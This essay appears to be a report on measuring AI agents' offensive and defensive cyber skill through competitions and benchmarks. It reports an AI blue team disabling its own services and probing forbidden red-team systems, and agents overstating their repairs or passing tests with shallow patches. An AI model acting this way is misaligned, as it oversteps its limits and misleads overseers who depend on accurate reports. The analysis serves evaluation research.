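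The penalty for downtime has followed an S-shaped curve since 2021. It is small for a short interruption, then rises quickly, and finally levels off because a service that works 10% of the time is hardly more useful than one that works 5% of the time. Mäses and colleagues say more research is needed to establish whether real users' patience follows this curve. Until then, the organisers must judge how much an hour of uptime is worth.

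They also compare three teams with nearly the same total. Two kept their services running well but contained attacks less successfully. The third was much better at resisting the red team but had worse uptime, most likely because of its own defensive measures. A hospital might prefer either of the first two, and an agency that holds secret files might prefer the third, but neither employer could see this difference from the totals alone.

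Differences among attackers are another source of error. Mäses and colleagues write that the red team can't treat all blue teams equally, because some of its members are more experienced and can carry out more sophisticated attacks. The organisers hold workshops beforehand to even out the attackers' skills. Mäses and colleagues add that linking the parts of an exercise more realistically can make teams harder to compare, because a team good enough to avoid a crisis may have fewer chances to show how well it communicates during one.

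### Four results for AI blue teams

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has entered AI teams in collegiate defence competitions since 2025, alongside entries in jeopardy contests.

| Competition | AI team's place | Conditions that affect the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Western regional qualifier, February 2025 | 10th of 28 | Attackers targeted it less aggressively than the student teams |
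| Western regional, March 2025 | 6th of 9 | It had no physical devices to defend |
| Western regional, March 2026 | 5th of 9 | It used 30–40 agents and lacked some physical devices; student teams had some access to Claude |
| National final, April 2026 | 7th of 11 | It used up to 32 agents against teams of eight students |

The first result is the weakest evidence, although it looks the best. Anthropic acknowledges the gentler treatment and calls the eight-hour event a preliminary experiment. Its researchers had also accidentally given Claude an outdated tool for running commands. The gentler treatment helped Claude and the outdated tool hurt it, but nobody knows which had the larger effect.

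In the 16-hour regional the following month, Claude had better tools and separate roles for tasks such as hardening and incident response. According to Anthropic, it kept its services running through attacks that did more damage to the human teams' services. But the students also had to defend vulnerable equipment, such as security cameras, that the organisers couldn't reproduce for the AI team.

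Both events exposed failures that a student would be unlikely to have. One server displayed an animated aquarium whenever anyone logged in. The fish, drawn in text characters, filled Claude's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. Software then summarised the session for a fresh copy of Claude, but the summary omitted that Claude had been trying to log in. Claude never got into that server. During the qualifier, its output eventually turned from defensive work to quasi-philosophical musing. Long events reveal such problems because the defender has to keep track of a changing network for hours.

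The move from sixth place to fifth in the western regional isn't good evidence of progress. One place in a field of nine could easily be luck, and the contest had changed. *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (Qweary, 2026) reports that each student team received $100 of Claude credit. The ranking therefore compared an all-AI team with students who could ask the same company's AI for help. The red team also used Claude.

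At the national final, the AI team finished seventh, behind six student teams and ahead of four. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, says that the AI team operated with little help from Anthropic's staff. Its placing was unofficial because competitors must be students and the rules exclude exhibition teams from the rankings. Dakota State University's *DSU wins National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition title* (2026) therefore counts ten teams, with the university's own in first place.

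Copies of one model tend to share its blind spots, so 32 agents don't necessarily have a four-to-one advantage over eight students. Because adding agents is mainly a matter of cost, a company choosing between agents and staff would learn more from a comparison at equal cost. The results also come from the models and tools of early 2026, and newer ones may well surpass them.

### What fifth place left out

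Anthropic's account covers only 2025, so the most detailed description of the 2026 regional comes from a red-team member who uses the pseudonym Qweary. Qweary had built an AI attack tool and persuaded Anthropic to pay for more of the red team's use of Claude. The description is one participant's view, and Qweary had an interest in showing how well AI-assisted attackers did.

According to Qweary, the AI team kept fewer services running than most of the student teams and lost more points to the red team. It was far more productive on injects, and Qweary believes it completed more of them than all the student teams combined. But the judges found over half of its answers nonsensical, invented or incomplete.

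The claim that one team submitted more answers than eight others combined is hard to take literally. Student teams at the northeast regional that month completed 88% of the injects, excluding an exit survey, according to figures in the Northeast Collegiate Cyber Defense League's *Regional Awards Ceremony* (2026). If the western students did roughly as well, one team could have submitted that many answers only by answering the same injects repeatedly. Qweary's impression of a very large number of answers may still be right.

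The finding that over half of the AI team's answers were judged poor also needs a human baseline. Across the 13 northeastern injects, the average mark was about 38%, ranging from 9% to 55%, so the students there also did badly on much of their business work. A share of rejected answers can't be compared directly with an average mark, and the two regions had different tasks and judges. The AI team's answers may have been worse than the students', but these figures don't establish that.

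A more worrying failure came on the second day, when the AI team began shutting down its own services after a router outage and an exchange of messages with the red team. It apparently believed that attackers had compromised the services. It eventually corrected itself, but many services were slow to recover. Service checks record this downtime the same way as downtime caused by an attacker, but the difference matters to anyone deciding whether to let an agent restart or disable systems without approval.

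Human defenders also damage their own networks, as the uptime losses at Locked Shields show. The northeastern organisers' list of overheard remarks includes a student announcing, "Someone's in our machines, I'm going to do another nuke." The AI team seems to have been unusual in how easily its opponents could provoke it into damaging its own network.

The AI team also began probing the red team's systems, which the competition forbids. Qweary says that the organisers spoke to the team about the rules. Under the national rules, attacking any system outside a team's own network means immediate disqualification, though regions can change these rules. A company whose security software attacked an outside computer could face legal trouble, and a buyer could not learn of that risk from the result "5th of 9".

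### Whether the ranking measures defence

Live defence competitions measure defence better than attack-based contests because they score defensive work directly. They also show when a team overreacts, loses track of tasks or reports badly, which captured flags would not reveal. A team that consistently finishes near the top has shown that it can run an unfamiliar small network under attack while answering requests from managers. Differences in rank among mid-table teams are much weaker evidence of skill, mainly because teams face different attackers.

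At the 2026 western regional, every attacker could attack every team, which should have made the pressure roughly comparable. But the red team's leader sometimes wanted more or less pressure on particular teams, and Qweary describes adjusting the attacks accordingly. The deductions also depended on what the attackers reported. Qweary filed more than 30 reports of successful attacks on the first day, compared with 5–10 per event before using the AI tool. An organiser then told the red team to report only attacks that were new, creative or particularly damaging, so a team that defended badly on the second day may have escaped some of the penalty.

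The national final had a different problem, which was that teams faced different attackers. According to Qweary's *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals* (2026), organisers assigned two to four attackers to each blue team, and attacks on other teams were very rare. Two veterans using Claude attacked the AI team. Under the logistic model of attackers and defenders, each team's losses then reflect only the gap between its ability and that of its own attackers. Against a different pair, the AI team might have finished fifth or ninth.

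A team's ranking can differ widely from an opponent's judgement of it. UT San Antonio finished sixth, but Qweary, one of its four attackers, calls it the best blue team they had ever faced because it repeatedly restored services and locked experienced attackers out. The four attackers had gained control of its main systems within 15 minutes, and the organisers accepted more than 2,500 points' worth of their attack reports. UT San Antonio says that its students had to rebuild their identity systems from scratch while business requests kept arriving, and the team's captain admitted that its defences were thin in places. Qweary attacked only this team at the final, so the praise can't show that it was better than the five teams above it.

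One part of the final allowed a fairer comparison, because the red team had planted the same malicious software on every team's network. According to Qweary, the sixth-placed team was the first to find it and removed it before the attackers could activate it. When the attackers activated it on the other teams' networks, the scoreboard turned almost entirely red for those teams. An attack that every team faces works as a common reference opponent, and organisers could report those results separately. A single attack is a narrow test, but several spread over two days would show whether a team had defended well or had been lucky enough to face weaker attackers.

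Rotating attackers between teams would also help, but it would make the competition less realistic. A real intruder may stay in a network for weeks and learn how its defenders behave. Attackers who had to move to a different team every few hours would lose that knowledge, and each newcomer might interfere with access that a colleague had gained. Organisers who think students learn more from a persistent opponent can reasonably keep each attacker on one team, even though this makes the ranking less accurate.

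Administrative work is part of a defender's job, but it can hide how well a team resists attack. Some injects are security tasks, such as the audit of access permissions and the evaluation of a system for collecting security logs at the northeast regional. Others, such as setting up a new kiosk, are closer to ordinary IT work. The inject score therefore mixes some of the best evidence of hardening and monitoring with evidence of whether a team can follow instructions and meet a deadline.

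Where injects carry half of the points, as in the northeast, a team gains as much by raising its average inject mark from 38% to 58% as by raising its service score from 70% to 90%. If most teams' service scores are close together, injects will decide much of the ranking. The AI team's fifth place at the western regional may be an example. According to Qweary, it trailed most of the student teams on services and lost more points to attackers, so its inject answers probably raised its rank, even though many of them were poor. The ranking therefore gives too optimistic a picture of how well AI agents keep a network running.

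## Controlled comparisons of AI agents attacking and defending

The AI team's seventh place at the 2026 collegiate final is hard to interpret because each team faced different attackers. Experiments with AI agents on both sides can hold the machines, the time limit and even the model constant. Researchers can also give the same agents separate attack and defence tasks and check whether the best attackers are the best defenders.

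### Twenty-three matches between copies of one model

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested whether AI agents are better at attacking or defending. They ran 23 attack-defence matches between two teams on a Hack The Box platform, for a total of 46 team entries. Each match lasted 15 minutes, and the teams played on identical Linux machines. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent working at the same time. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025.

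A team could earn up to 300 points for attacking: 100 for a flag that an ordinary user could read and 200 for one that required full control of the machine. It could earn up to 200 more for availability, in two awards of up to 100 each, based on checks that its services worked. The platform gave no points for patching a flaw.

The researchers therefore read the agents' logs to see what each had done. They counted an attack as successful if the agent gained initial access, meaning it could log in or run commands on the opponent's machine. They compared the rate of successful attacks with the rate of successful defences under three increasingly strict definitions of successful defence. In the table, *p* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true rates were equal.

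| Outcome | Entries (of 46) | Rate | *p*, compared with initial access | 95% interval for defence rate minus attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 13 | 28.3% | | |
| Patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% | 0.019 | 7 to 46 points |
| Patched a flaw and kept full availability | 11 | 23.9% | 0.81 | −22 to 14 points |
| Patched a flaw, kept full availability and had no intrusion | 7 | 15.2% | 0.21 | −30 to 4 points |

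Defenders succeeded almost twice as often as attackers under the loosest definition of a successful defense, but about half as often under the strictest. The agents' actions are the same in every row, so the answer to the researchers' question depends on what a defender is supposed to achieve. A software maintainer who wants draft patches to review might care most about the 54.3%, while a hospital would care more about the 15.2%.

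The two non-significant results don't establish near-parity between attack and defence, although Balassone and colleagues interpret them that way. The interval for patching with full availability is compatible with both no difference and attackers succeeding 22 percentage points more often. The experiment was too small to detect anything but large differences. Assuming a true initial access rate of 28%, it had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true defence rate was below about 7% or above about 57%.

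To show that two rates are practically equal, researchers would first choose a difference too small to matter, such as 10 points, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference between the rates lies within 10 points of zero. With rates near 26%, this would take about 150 entries for each rate, even if the observed rates were identical.

### Full marks without defending

In these matches, the availability score revealed little about defence. On the machines Maryam, Snowbell, Intertwined and Police, neither team detected or patched a flaw, neither attacker got in, and all eight entries received the full 200 points. On Grapple, neither team detected or patched a flaw either, but one attacker got in, and both teams still received 200 points.

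Of the 25 entries that earned full availability, 13 had neither detected nor patched anything. Entries that patched a flaw kept full availability less often (44%) than those that didn't (67%), partly because defending agents often changed unrelated settings, such as those for remote login, and broke services. Average availability scores barely differed between teams whose machine an attacker had entered (162 points) and the rest (158).

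Twelve of the 23 matches were draws. Balassone and colleagues attribute three of the 11 wins to captured flags, but in two of those, on Workspace and Envy, each team had captured one flag and availability decided the result. The winner on Envy had spotted a flaw, left it unpatched and lost a flag to the attacker, but still had full availability. Flags decided only the match on Jayne, where the attacking agent found a password in an old command history, reused it to log in, and took full control through a misconfigured program. Its team won 350 to 100, despite scoring only 50 points for availability.

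Both teams used the same model, so none of these wins could reflect a difference in ability between models. Team 2 still won nine of the 11, and a leaderboard would have placed its copy of Claude well above the other. This may be luck, because evenly matched teams would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time. The order and settings of the agents, which the researchers didn't vary between matches, could also have favoured one side.

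### Weaknesses in the comparison

The attack and defence tasks weren't equally hard. Defenders started with full administrative access to their machine, while attackers had only a network address. Under the loosest definition of a successful defence, a defender could patch one flaw and leave others open. The strictest definition gave the defender credit for keeping out an attacker who never found a way to attempt a break-in.

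Hack The Box didn't supply a list of the flaws on each machine, so the researchers couldn't work out what share of them the defenders had missed, or whether an attack had failed because the defence was good. They also had to intervene during matches, so the rates describe agents with some human help. Attacking agents struggled with a tool for controlling a remote machine, and defending agents needed redirecting when they worked on irrelevant settings.

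Entries from the same match were not independent. In 16 of the 23 matches, either both teams patched a flaw or neither did, mostly because they were defending identical machines. A permutation test that randomly swaps the attack and defence counts within each match gives *p* = 0.05 for the first comparison instead of 0.019. Balassone and colleagues call their assumption of independence conservative and expect a paired analysis to strengthen the result, but this one weakens it. The advantage for patching is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than they reported.

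A newer model might complete more attacks in 15 minutes, and might also patch with fewer mistakes. If it improved equally in both roles, the rate of intrusion could stay the same. Balassone and Mayoral-Vilches work for Alias Robotics, which builds CAI, the agent software they tested, and the paper ends by recommending CAI to defenders.

### Matches between different models

Alias Robotics later ran matches between different models. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) put the company's own model, alias1, against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 for 20 minutes on each of ten machines. As in the earlier matches, a team could earn up to 300 points per machine for flags. It also earned 13 points for each round in which its service worked and lost points when the service failed. If each minute's check counted as a round, a team could earn about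 260 points per machine by leaving a working service alone.

Against GPT-5, alias1 won on two machines, tied on four and lost on four. Against Claude Sonnet 4, it won on three, tied on five and lost on two. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues suggest that the ties reflect comparable abilities. But their timelines show few successful attacks and frequent service failures, so some ties may have come from both teams failing in the same way.

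They also compared complete agents, each made up of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its actions. On two of the easiest machines, CAI with alias1 scored more than 2.6 times as many points as the next best agent. That figure uses CAI's best scores from four matchups, while each rival played only one. CAI's lead was smaller in individual matchups, where it took 57% of the points against each of its two strongest rivals, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The company wrote all the challenges and the winning agent, so an independent test would be more convincing.

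A win in any of these matches could come from capturing more flags or from keeping services up, and the published win rates don't separate the two.

### Whether the best attackers are the best defenders

To check whether attack skill tracks defence skill, researchers need separate scores for each from the same systems. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, collected these for eight agents using 40 vulnerabilities in 25 real software systems. Organisations had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485 for reports of the flaws. Each flaw appeared in three tasks:

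- **Detect:** find a flaw in the software without a description and write an exploit that proves it.
- **Exploit:** write an exploit for a flaw described in a report.
- **Patch:** repair a described flaw so that the researchers' exploit fails and the software still works.

Agents had up to three attempts at each task. Five of the eight agents ran in the same custom harness, which let the model type commands directly. The other three used commercial coding tools.

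| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with o3-high | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| Codex with o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Custom harness with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Custom harness with GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Custom harness with DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| Custom harness with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
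| Custom harness with o3-high | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |

Across all eight agents, Exploit and Patch scores correlate at only 0.12. Codex with o4-mini was the worst at exploiting flaws and tied for best at repairing them. But among the five agents in the custom harness, the correlation is 0.80. Both estimates are imprecise, with rough 95% intervals of −0.64 to 0.76 for the eight agents and −0.28 to 0.99 for the five.

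Two studies allow the same comparison with newer models. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents found a memory-safety flaw in an open-source program and produced an input that crashed the program, and how often they could repair a flaw when given such an input. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested seven systems on attack and repair tasks built around the same flaws, in five software environments with no published exploits or fixes for those flaws. It scored the tasks from 0 to 1, with partial credit. It also tested three systems on 209 flaws that were already public.

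| Comparison | Systems | Correlation between attack and repair | Where the rankings agree or diverge |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BountyBench*, all agents | 8 | 0.12 | Codex with o4-mini was last at exploiting and tied for first at patching |
| *BountyBench*, custom harness only | 5 | 0.80 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet was first at both |
| *CyberGym-E2E*, earlier models | 5 | −0.07 | GPT-5.2-Codex was first at finding crashes and last at patching |
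| *CyberGym-E2E*, newer models | 3 | Too few systems | GPT-5.4 was first at both |
| Heldt and colleagues, unpublished flaws | 7 | −0.19 | Qwen 3.8 Max was third at attack and last at repair; GLM-5.3 was second and first |
| Heldt and colleagues, public flaws | 3 | Too few systems | GPT-5.5 was first at both; Claude Opus 4.7 was second at attack and last at repair |

The low correlations don't prove that the two abilities are unrelated, because the groups are small and one system can change the sign. Without Qwen 3.8 Max, for example, the correlation of −0.19 becomes 0.12. In two of the five environments with unpublished flaws, no system earned any points for repair, which restricted the range of repair scores. Still, in each of the larger comparisons, a laboratory that chose its repair agent by attack score could have chosen a poor one.

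Heldt and colleagues' results on public flaws also show that an agent can exploit a flaw without being able to repair it. Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 167 of the 209 flaws and repaired 120, so it exploited at least 47 that it did not repair. Among types of flaw with at least ten cases, its two success rates differed most on use-after-free flaws, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Opus 4.7 exploited all 20 of these but repaired only 11. GPT-5.3-Codex exploited slightly fewer of the 209 flaws than Opus 4.7, 161, but repaired more, 175.

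EVMbench offers a less complete comparison. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presents it as a test of detecting, patching and exploiting serious flaws in smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency). According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*, GPT-5.3-Codex exploited the most flaws, at 72%, and patched 41.5%, while Claude Opus 4.6 detected the most, at 45.6%. TechInformed's *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench to test AI agents on smart contracts* notes that patching and exploiting were each tested on smaller sets of flaws than detection, so the gap between 72% and 41.5% doesn't necessarily mean that patching was harder.

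### General ability, tools and transfer

Even a high correlation between attack and defence scores wouldn't show that learning to attack makes a model better at defence. A more capable model may read code more carefully, keep track of longer tasks and make fewer mistakes, all of which help in both roles. If attack scores correlate *r*₁ with this general ability, defence scores correlate *r*₂ with it, and nothing else connects attack and defence scores, the two will correlate at *r*₁ × *r*₂. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are both 0.9, the result is 0.81, about the same as the correlation across the five agents in the custom harness.

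Progress between generations of models has the same effect. The correlation of −0.07 in *CyberGym-E2E* comes from models of roughly the same age. Adding the three newer models raises it to 0.56, because they generally did better at both tasks. The newer models also faced an expanded set of flaws, so the 0.56 is only approximate. Attack and defence scores plotted over several years will probably rise together, but that is little help in choosing which of today's leading models to use for defence.

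The choice of harness can strengthen or weaken the correlation between attack and defense scores. In *BountyBench*, moving o3-high from the custom harness to Codex raised its Patch score from 35% to 90% but its Exploit score only from 37.5% to 47.5%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet patched far more in Claude Code than in the custom harness but exploited somewhat less, though the custom harness used a version with extended reasoning. Zhang, Ji and colleagues suggest that the commercial tools' functions for reading and editing files help with patching but do little for exploits. In *CyberGym-E2E*, by contrast, moving Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Claude Code to the OpenHands harness lowered both scores.

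Refusals and budgets also affect scores, though they have little to do with skill. Codex refused 14.1% of the time with o3-high and 11.2% with o4-mini, which could lower its attack scores even on tasks it was able to do. Shi and colleagues gave each agent $10 per task, and more expensive models ran out sooner. Removing that limit narrowed the gap between Claude Opus 4.6's attack and defence scores. It found crashes in 66.3% of tasks instead of 39.7%, while its patching score rose only from 84.1% to 85.8%.

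None of these studies ran the kind of experiment needed to test whether attack skill transfers to defense. Researchers could train one copy of a model on attack tasks and another on the same amount of ordinary programming, then compare how well the two repair unfamiliar software in the same harness.

### When the defender has to find the flaw

Most of the repair scores above come from agents that already had information about the flaw. Real defenders often have to find the flaw first, as attackers do. In the AI Cyber Challenge, systems seldom tried to repair flaws they had missed. Shi and colleagues found that repair similarly depended on discovery. Claude Opus 4.5 repaired 82.3% of flaws when given a crashing input, but it completed a valid repair in only 19.2% of tasks when it had no information and had to find a flaw first.

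Across the five earlier systems, the share of tasks in which an agent found a crash correlates at 0.98 with the share in which it then made a valid repair. The correlation is partly a product of the test, which counted a repair only if the agent had first found a crash. But in practice, too, an agent must find an unreported flaw before it can repair it. A score for finding vulnerabilities may therefore help in choosing an agent to audit code, even if it poorly predicts which agent will write the best patch for a known flaw. EVMbench's developers similarly concluded that discovery was the main bottleneck, according to *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026).

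The newer systems in *CyberGym-E2E* produced valid patches for more than 90% of the tasks in which they found a crash. That figure probably overstates how well they repaired the software. Shi and colleagues found that a small share of the patches only added a check at the point of the crash and left the cause in place, yet passed the automatic tests.

Heldt and colleagues ran repeated rounds between agents in which the attacker could read the defender's patch and try to get around it. The defender changed the code in 117 rounds, and the attacker won 115 of them. The attacker also won if the defender's change broke the program, so these wins aren't necessarily defeats of working patches. The rounds were also parts of continuing sessions, so they weren't independent trials.

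A separate analysis, which is easier to interpret, covered 524 periods between code changes during which the original exploit no longer worked. Another exploit succeeded in 92 of them (18%). In some of those periods, defenders were still partway through their work. Even so, a benchmark that tests only the original exploit will count some inadequate repairs as successes.

Agents also often overestimated their own repairs. In nine of 12 sampled cases where an agent said it had completely repaired an unpublished flaw, the repair received less than full credit. A defender who trusts such a report may leave a system exposed for months, whereas an attacker usually finds out at once whether an exploit works.

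### Tests of defence alone

Some recent benchmarks measure only defence. For *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in real open-source software and asked eleven agents to find and repair them. The agents received a description of the system and the threats it faced, but were not told the type, location or number of flaws. A repair passed only if it blocked the researchers' exploits and kept the software's existing functions working. The 250 tasks covered 185 types of weakness, from memory errors to faulty access control.

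Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest success rate, at 67.1% of attempts, and the next three agents were within three percentage points of it. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues divided the tasks into ten classes, and each of the top four agents led at least one outright. GPT-6 Astra, fourth overall, was the best at cryptography and secrets. Agents with similar overall repair scores can therefore differ in ways that matter to someone defending a particular kind of software.

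Different repair tests can also rank the same models differently. GLM-5.3 had the highest repair score of the seven systems that Heldt and colleagues tested, and Qwen 3.8 Max scored zero. In *CWE-bench*, Qwen 3.8 Max succeeded in 45.4% of attempts and GLM-5.3 in 42.0%, the lowest rate of the eleven. Both models used the OpenCode harness in both studies, but the tasks were different and the gap in *CWE-bench* is small. Still, if rankings can depend on the repair test, a weak correlation between attack and repair may partly be due to the particular test used.

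Repair is also only one of a defender's tasks. Meta and CrowdStrike's CyberSOCEval tests malware analysis and reasoning about threat reports, and Microsoft's ExCyTIn-Bench tests how well agents investigate attacks using security logs. These tasks are closer to monitoring and incident response, but neither benchmark includes matching attack tasks, so neither can show by itself whether agents that are good at attacking are also good at analysis.

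In *CAIBench*, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues gave several models both threat-intelligence questions and attack puzzles, which allows a rough comparison of defensive and offensive ability. Alias Robotics' older model, alias0, scored 74% on questions about interpreting threat data, while GPT-5 scored 61%. On puzzles from Cybench, GPT-5 solved 28% and alias0 solved 14%. Answering questions about threats is much easier than investigating a live intrusion, but the change in ranking is another reason to test a model on the defensive work it will actually do.

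## AI scores on attack-only tests compared with real security work

Tests of AI in security mostly measure attacking skill. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security benchmarks, and only one focuses explicitly on defence. In the others, a model must solve puzzles, exploit known flaws or break into simulated networks.

Researchers could test how well puzzle scores predict real security work by giving a dozen models of about the same age the same budget to examine the same real software. They would then compare each model's puzzle score with the number of flaws it found that maintainers confirmed and repaired. With 12 models, the correlation would have to exceed about .58 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The available evidence is less direct and comes from separate contests, trials and company reports.

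### What AI systems have scored

| Test | Result | Was anyone defending? | Did detection cost points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five jeopardy contests, March–June 2025 | Claude came 297th of 10,460 teams in one and solved nothing in two | No | No |
| Hack The Box's NeuroGrid, November 2025 | The best human-only team solved all 36 puzzles; the best AI-assisted team solved 32 | No defenders reported | No penalty reported |
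| The Last Ones, a simulated network, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it | No | No |
| Codegate final, July 2026 | An AI entrant came 18th | No defenders reported | No penalty reported |
| Zero Energy, a simulated network, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs | Automated protection only | No penalty reported |

Claude's 2025 contest results are out of date, but they show how much a rank depends on the other teams and on timing. Anthropic reports that Claude solved 32 of 41 puzzles in picoCTF, a contest aimed at high-school students. A few weeks later it solved none in PlaidCTF, where about 70% of teams also solved none. In a contest run by Airbnb for about 180 teams, it solved 13 of 30 puzzles in the first hour and was in fourth place. It solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th. In a Hack The Box contest it came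 30th of 161 after the researcher in charge started it 32 minutes late. Anthropic estimates that it would have come 22nd if it had started on time.

The AI entrant at Codegate, an annual contest in Seoul, which the organisers developed with the South Korean university KAIST, also slipped down the rankings. *KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경* (김, 2026) put it seventh on the first day, and *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026) gives its final place as 18th. That is close to last among the 20 teams in the general division final, but those teams had come through a qualifying round with entrants from 88 countries. The result doesn't compare AI with unaided people either, because 유 reports that the way teams combined several AI models helped decide who won.

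Korean newspapers call Codegate a hacking-defence contest. 서울신문's *착한 해커들의 대결* (2026) even presents it as a test of defensive ability, although the activity the article describes is solving technical problems.

Hack The Box, which sells such contests, covered two of them in its August 2026 report. In one, NeuroGrid, AI-assisted and human-only teams worked on the same puzzles. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the AI-assisted teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams across the whole field, but only 1.69 times among the top 5%. The gap may be smaller at the top partly because the number of puzzles limits it. If strong human teams solve 20 of 36 puzzles on average, no other group can solve more than 1.8 times as many.

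At the company's larger 2026 contest, 17 of the top 25 teams had registered an AI agent, compared with 16 of the next 75. This could mean that agents help teams rank higher, or that the best teams adopt new tools first. The report's researchers said their findings did not establish that AI caused the better results, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box*.

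The most recent and strongest result comes from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Two OpenAI models broke into the hardest simulated network the institute had built. The models had no human help, and the designers had not planted a route for them to find. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

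The models had to recover the hash (a scrambled form) of one administrator's password. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, notes that the network ran automated endpoint protection but had no security team or AI to respond to incidents. The institute had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it worked badly in the simulation. A misconfigured router also gave the models more access at the start than the designers intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the test can't show whether a model would avoid detection or keep its access on a live network.

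### What Mythos Preview's scores predicted

Claude Mythos Preview provides the closest thing to a before-and-after test. It scored far above earlier models, and Anthropic then gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing to secure their own software.

Epoch AI, a research group, combined the benchmark scores into a single index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of the benchmarks measure skill at exploiting known flaws. In this case, the scores matched an ability outside the benchmarks. In Anthropic's own tests on real software, the model often produced exploits that let an attacker run any code, which earlier models rarely managed.

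The scores are less informative about finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded flaws rated high or critical exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May. Part of this apparent gain may come from spending, since Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in usage credits. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased.

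The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. It found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did much better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. But if curl had few flaws left, even a much better model would have found few. A fairer comparison would give an old model and a new one the same budget on code that no AI had examined.

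Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges how serious a flaw is. Both matter a great deal to the people who triage reports, but an exploit benchmark measures neither directly. Epoch AI thinks the model's skill at exploits partly explains the fewer false alarms, because a working exploit confirms that a flaw is real. Attack skill therefore seems to have helped with one defensive task. The counts of recorded flaws don't measure how quickly anyone repaired them.

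### Live networks and bug bounties

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested people and AI agents on an organisation's live network. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, "performs favorably" against the professionals, at a fraction of the cost. The same study sounds like a defeat for AI in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), which reports that AI found 9 flaws and people found 49. Both descriptions could be right if 49 is the total for all the professionals together.

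Even on this real network, being detected had few consequences, because the IT team knew about the test and approved flagged actions that it would normally have blocked. Participants worked for up to ten hours, while most professional tests last one to two weeks. The sample was also too small for meaningful statistical tests. The study is good evidence that an agent can find real flaws in an organisation that allows it to search for them, but it doesn't establish whether puzzle scores would have predicted which agent did best.

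The AI Security Institute has also tried several leading models on a test copy of its own systems. All of them found problems worth fixing, though their strengths differed. An organisation that has never had its systems reviewed this way may gain more from running any leading model and fixing what it finds than from choosing the best one.

In bug bounties, companies pay outsiders for reports of flaws in real software. The security company XBOW announced in June 2025 that its AI agent had reached the top of the US leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounty programmes. Hackers there gain reputation points when a company accepts a report as valid, and gain more if the payment is relatively large. They lose points when a company rejects a report as irrelevant or as spam. In a CTF, players score by capturing a flag, and nobody has to decide whether the flaw was worth knowing about.

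Hackers earn reputation for accepted reports, but the company's own developers repair the flaws, so reputation doesn't measure defence. Hackers can also earn some points for a flaw that somebody else has already reported, which adds little to the company's security. Points accumulate, so an agent that examines hundreds of websites can outrank a more skilled person who studies three. XBOW's staff checked the agent's reports before submitting them, so its rank partly reflects human triage. Because the companies have invited the testing, an agent loses nothing by being noticed.

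The ranking is good evidence that an AI system can find many flaws that companies care about. It would be better evidence of skill if it came with the number of systems examined, the share of reports accepted and the amount spent. XBOW also has an internal benchmark for attacks on websites, with published results for six models. If XBOW compared those scores with the number of reports that companies accepted from each model, at equal cost, it would come close to the study that is needed.

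### Why a high score may not carry over

A score can overstate real performance and still rank models correctly. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* cites an earlier benchmark, CVE-Bench, for a 3.5- to 6-fold drop in success from CTF puzzles to real, published flaws. If every model's success fell by the same factor, a laboratory could still choose the best one by its puzzle score, though that model would succeed less often on real flaws. Puzzle scores become an unreliable guide when the drop differs between models, and several features of attack tests could cause that.

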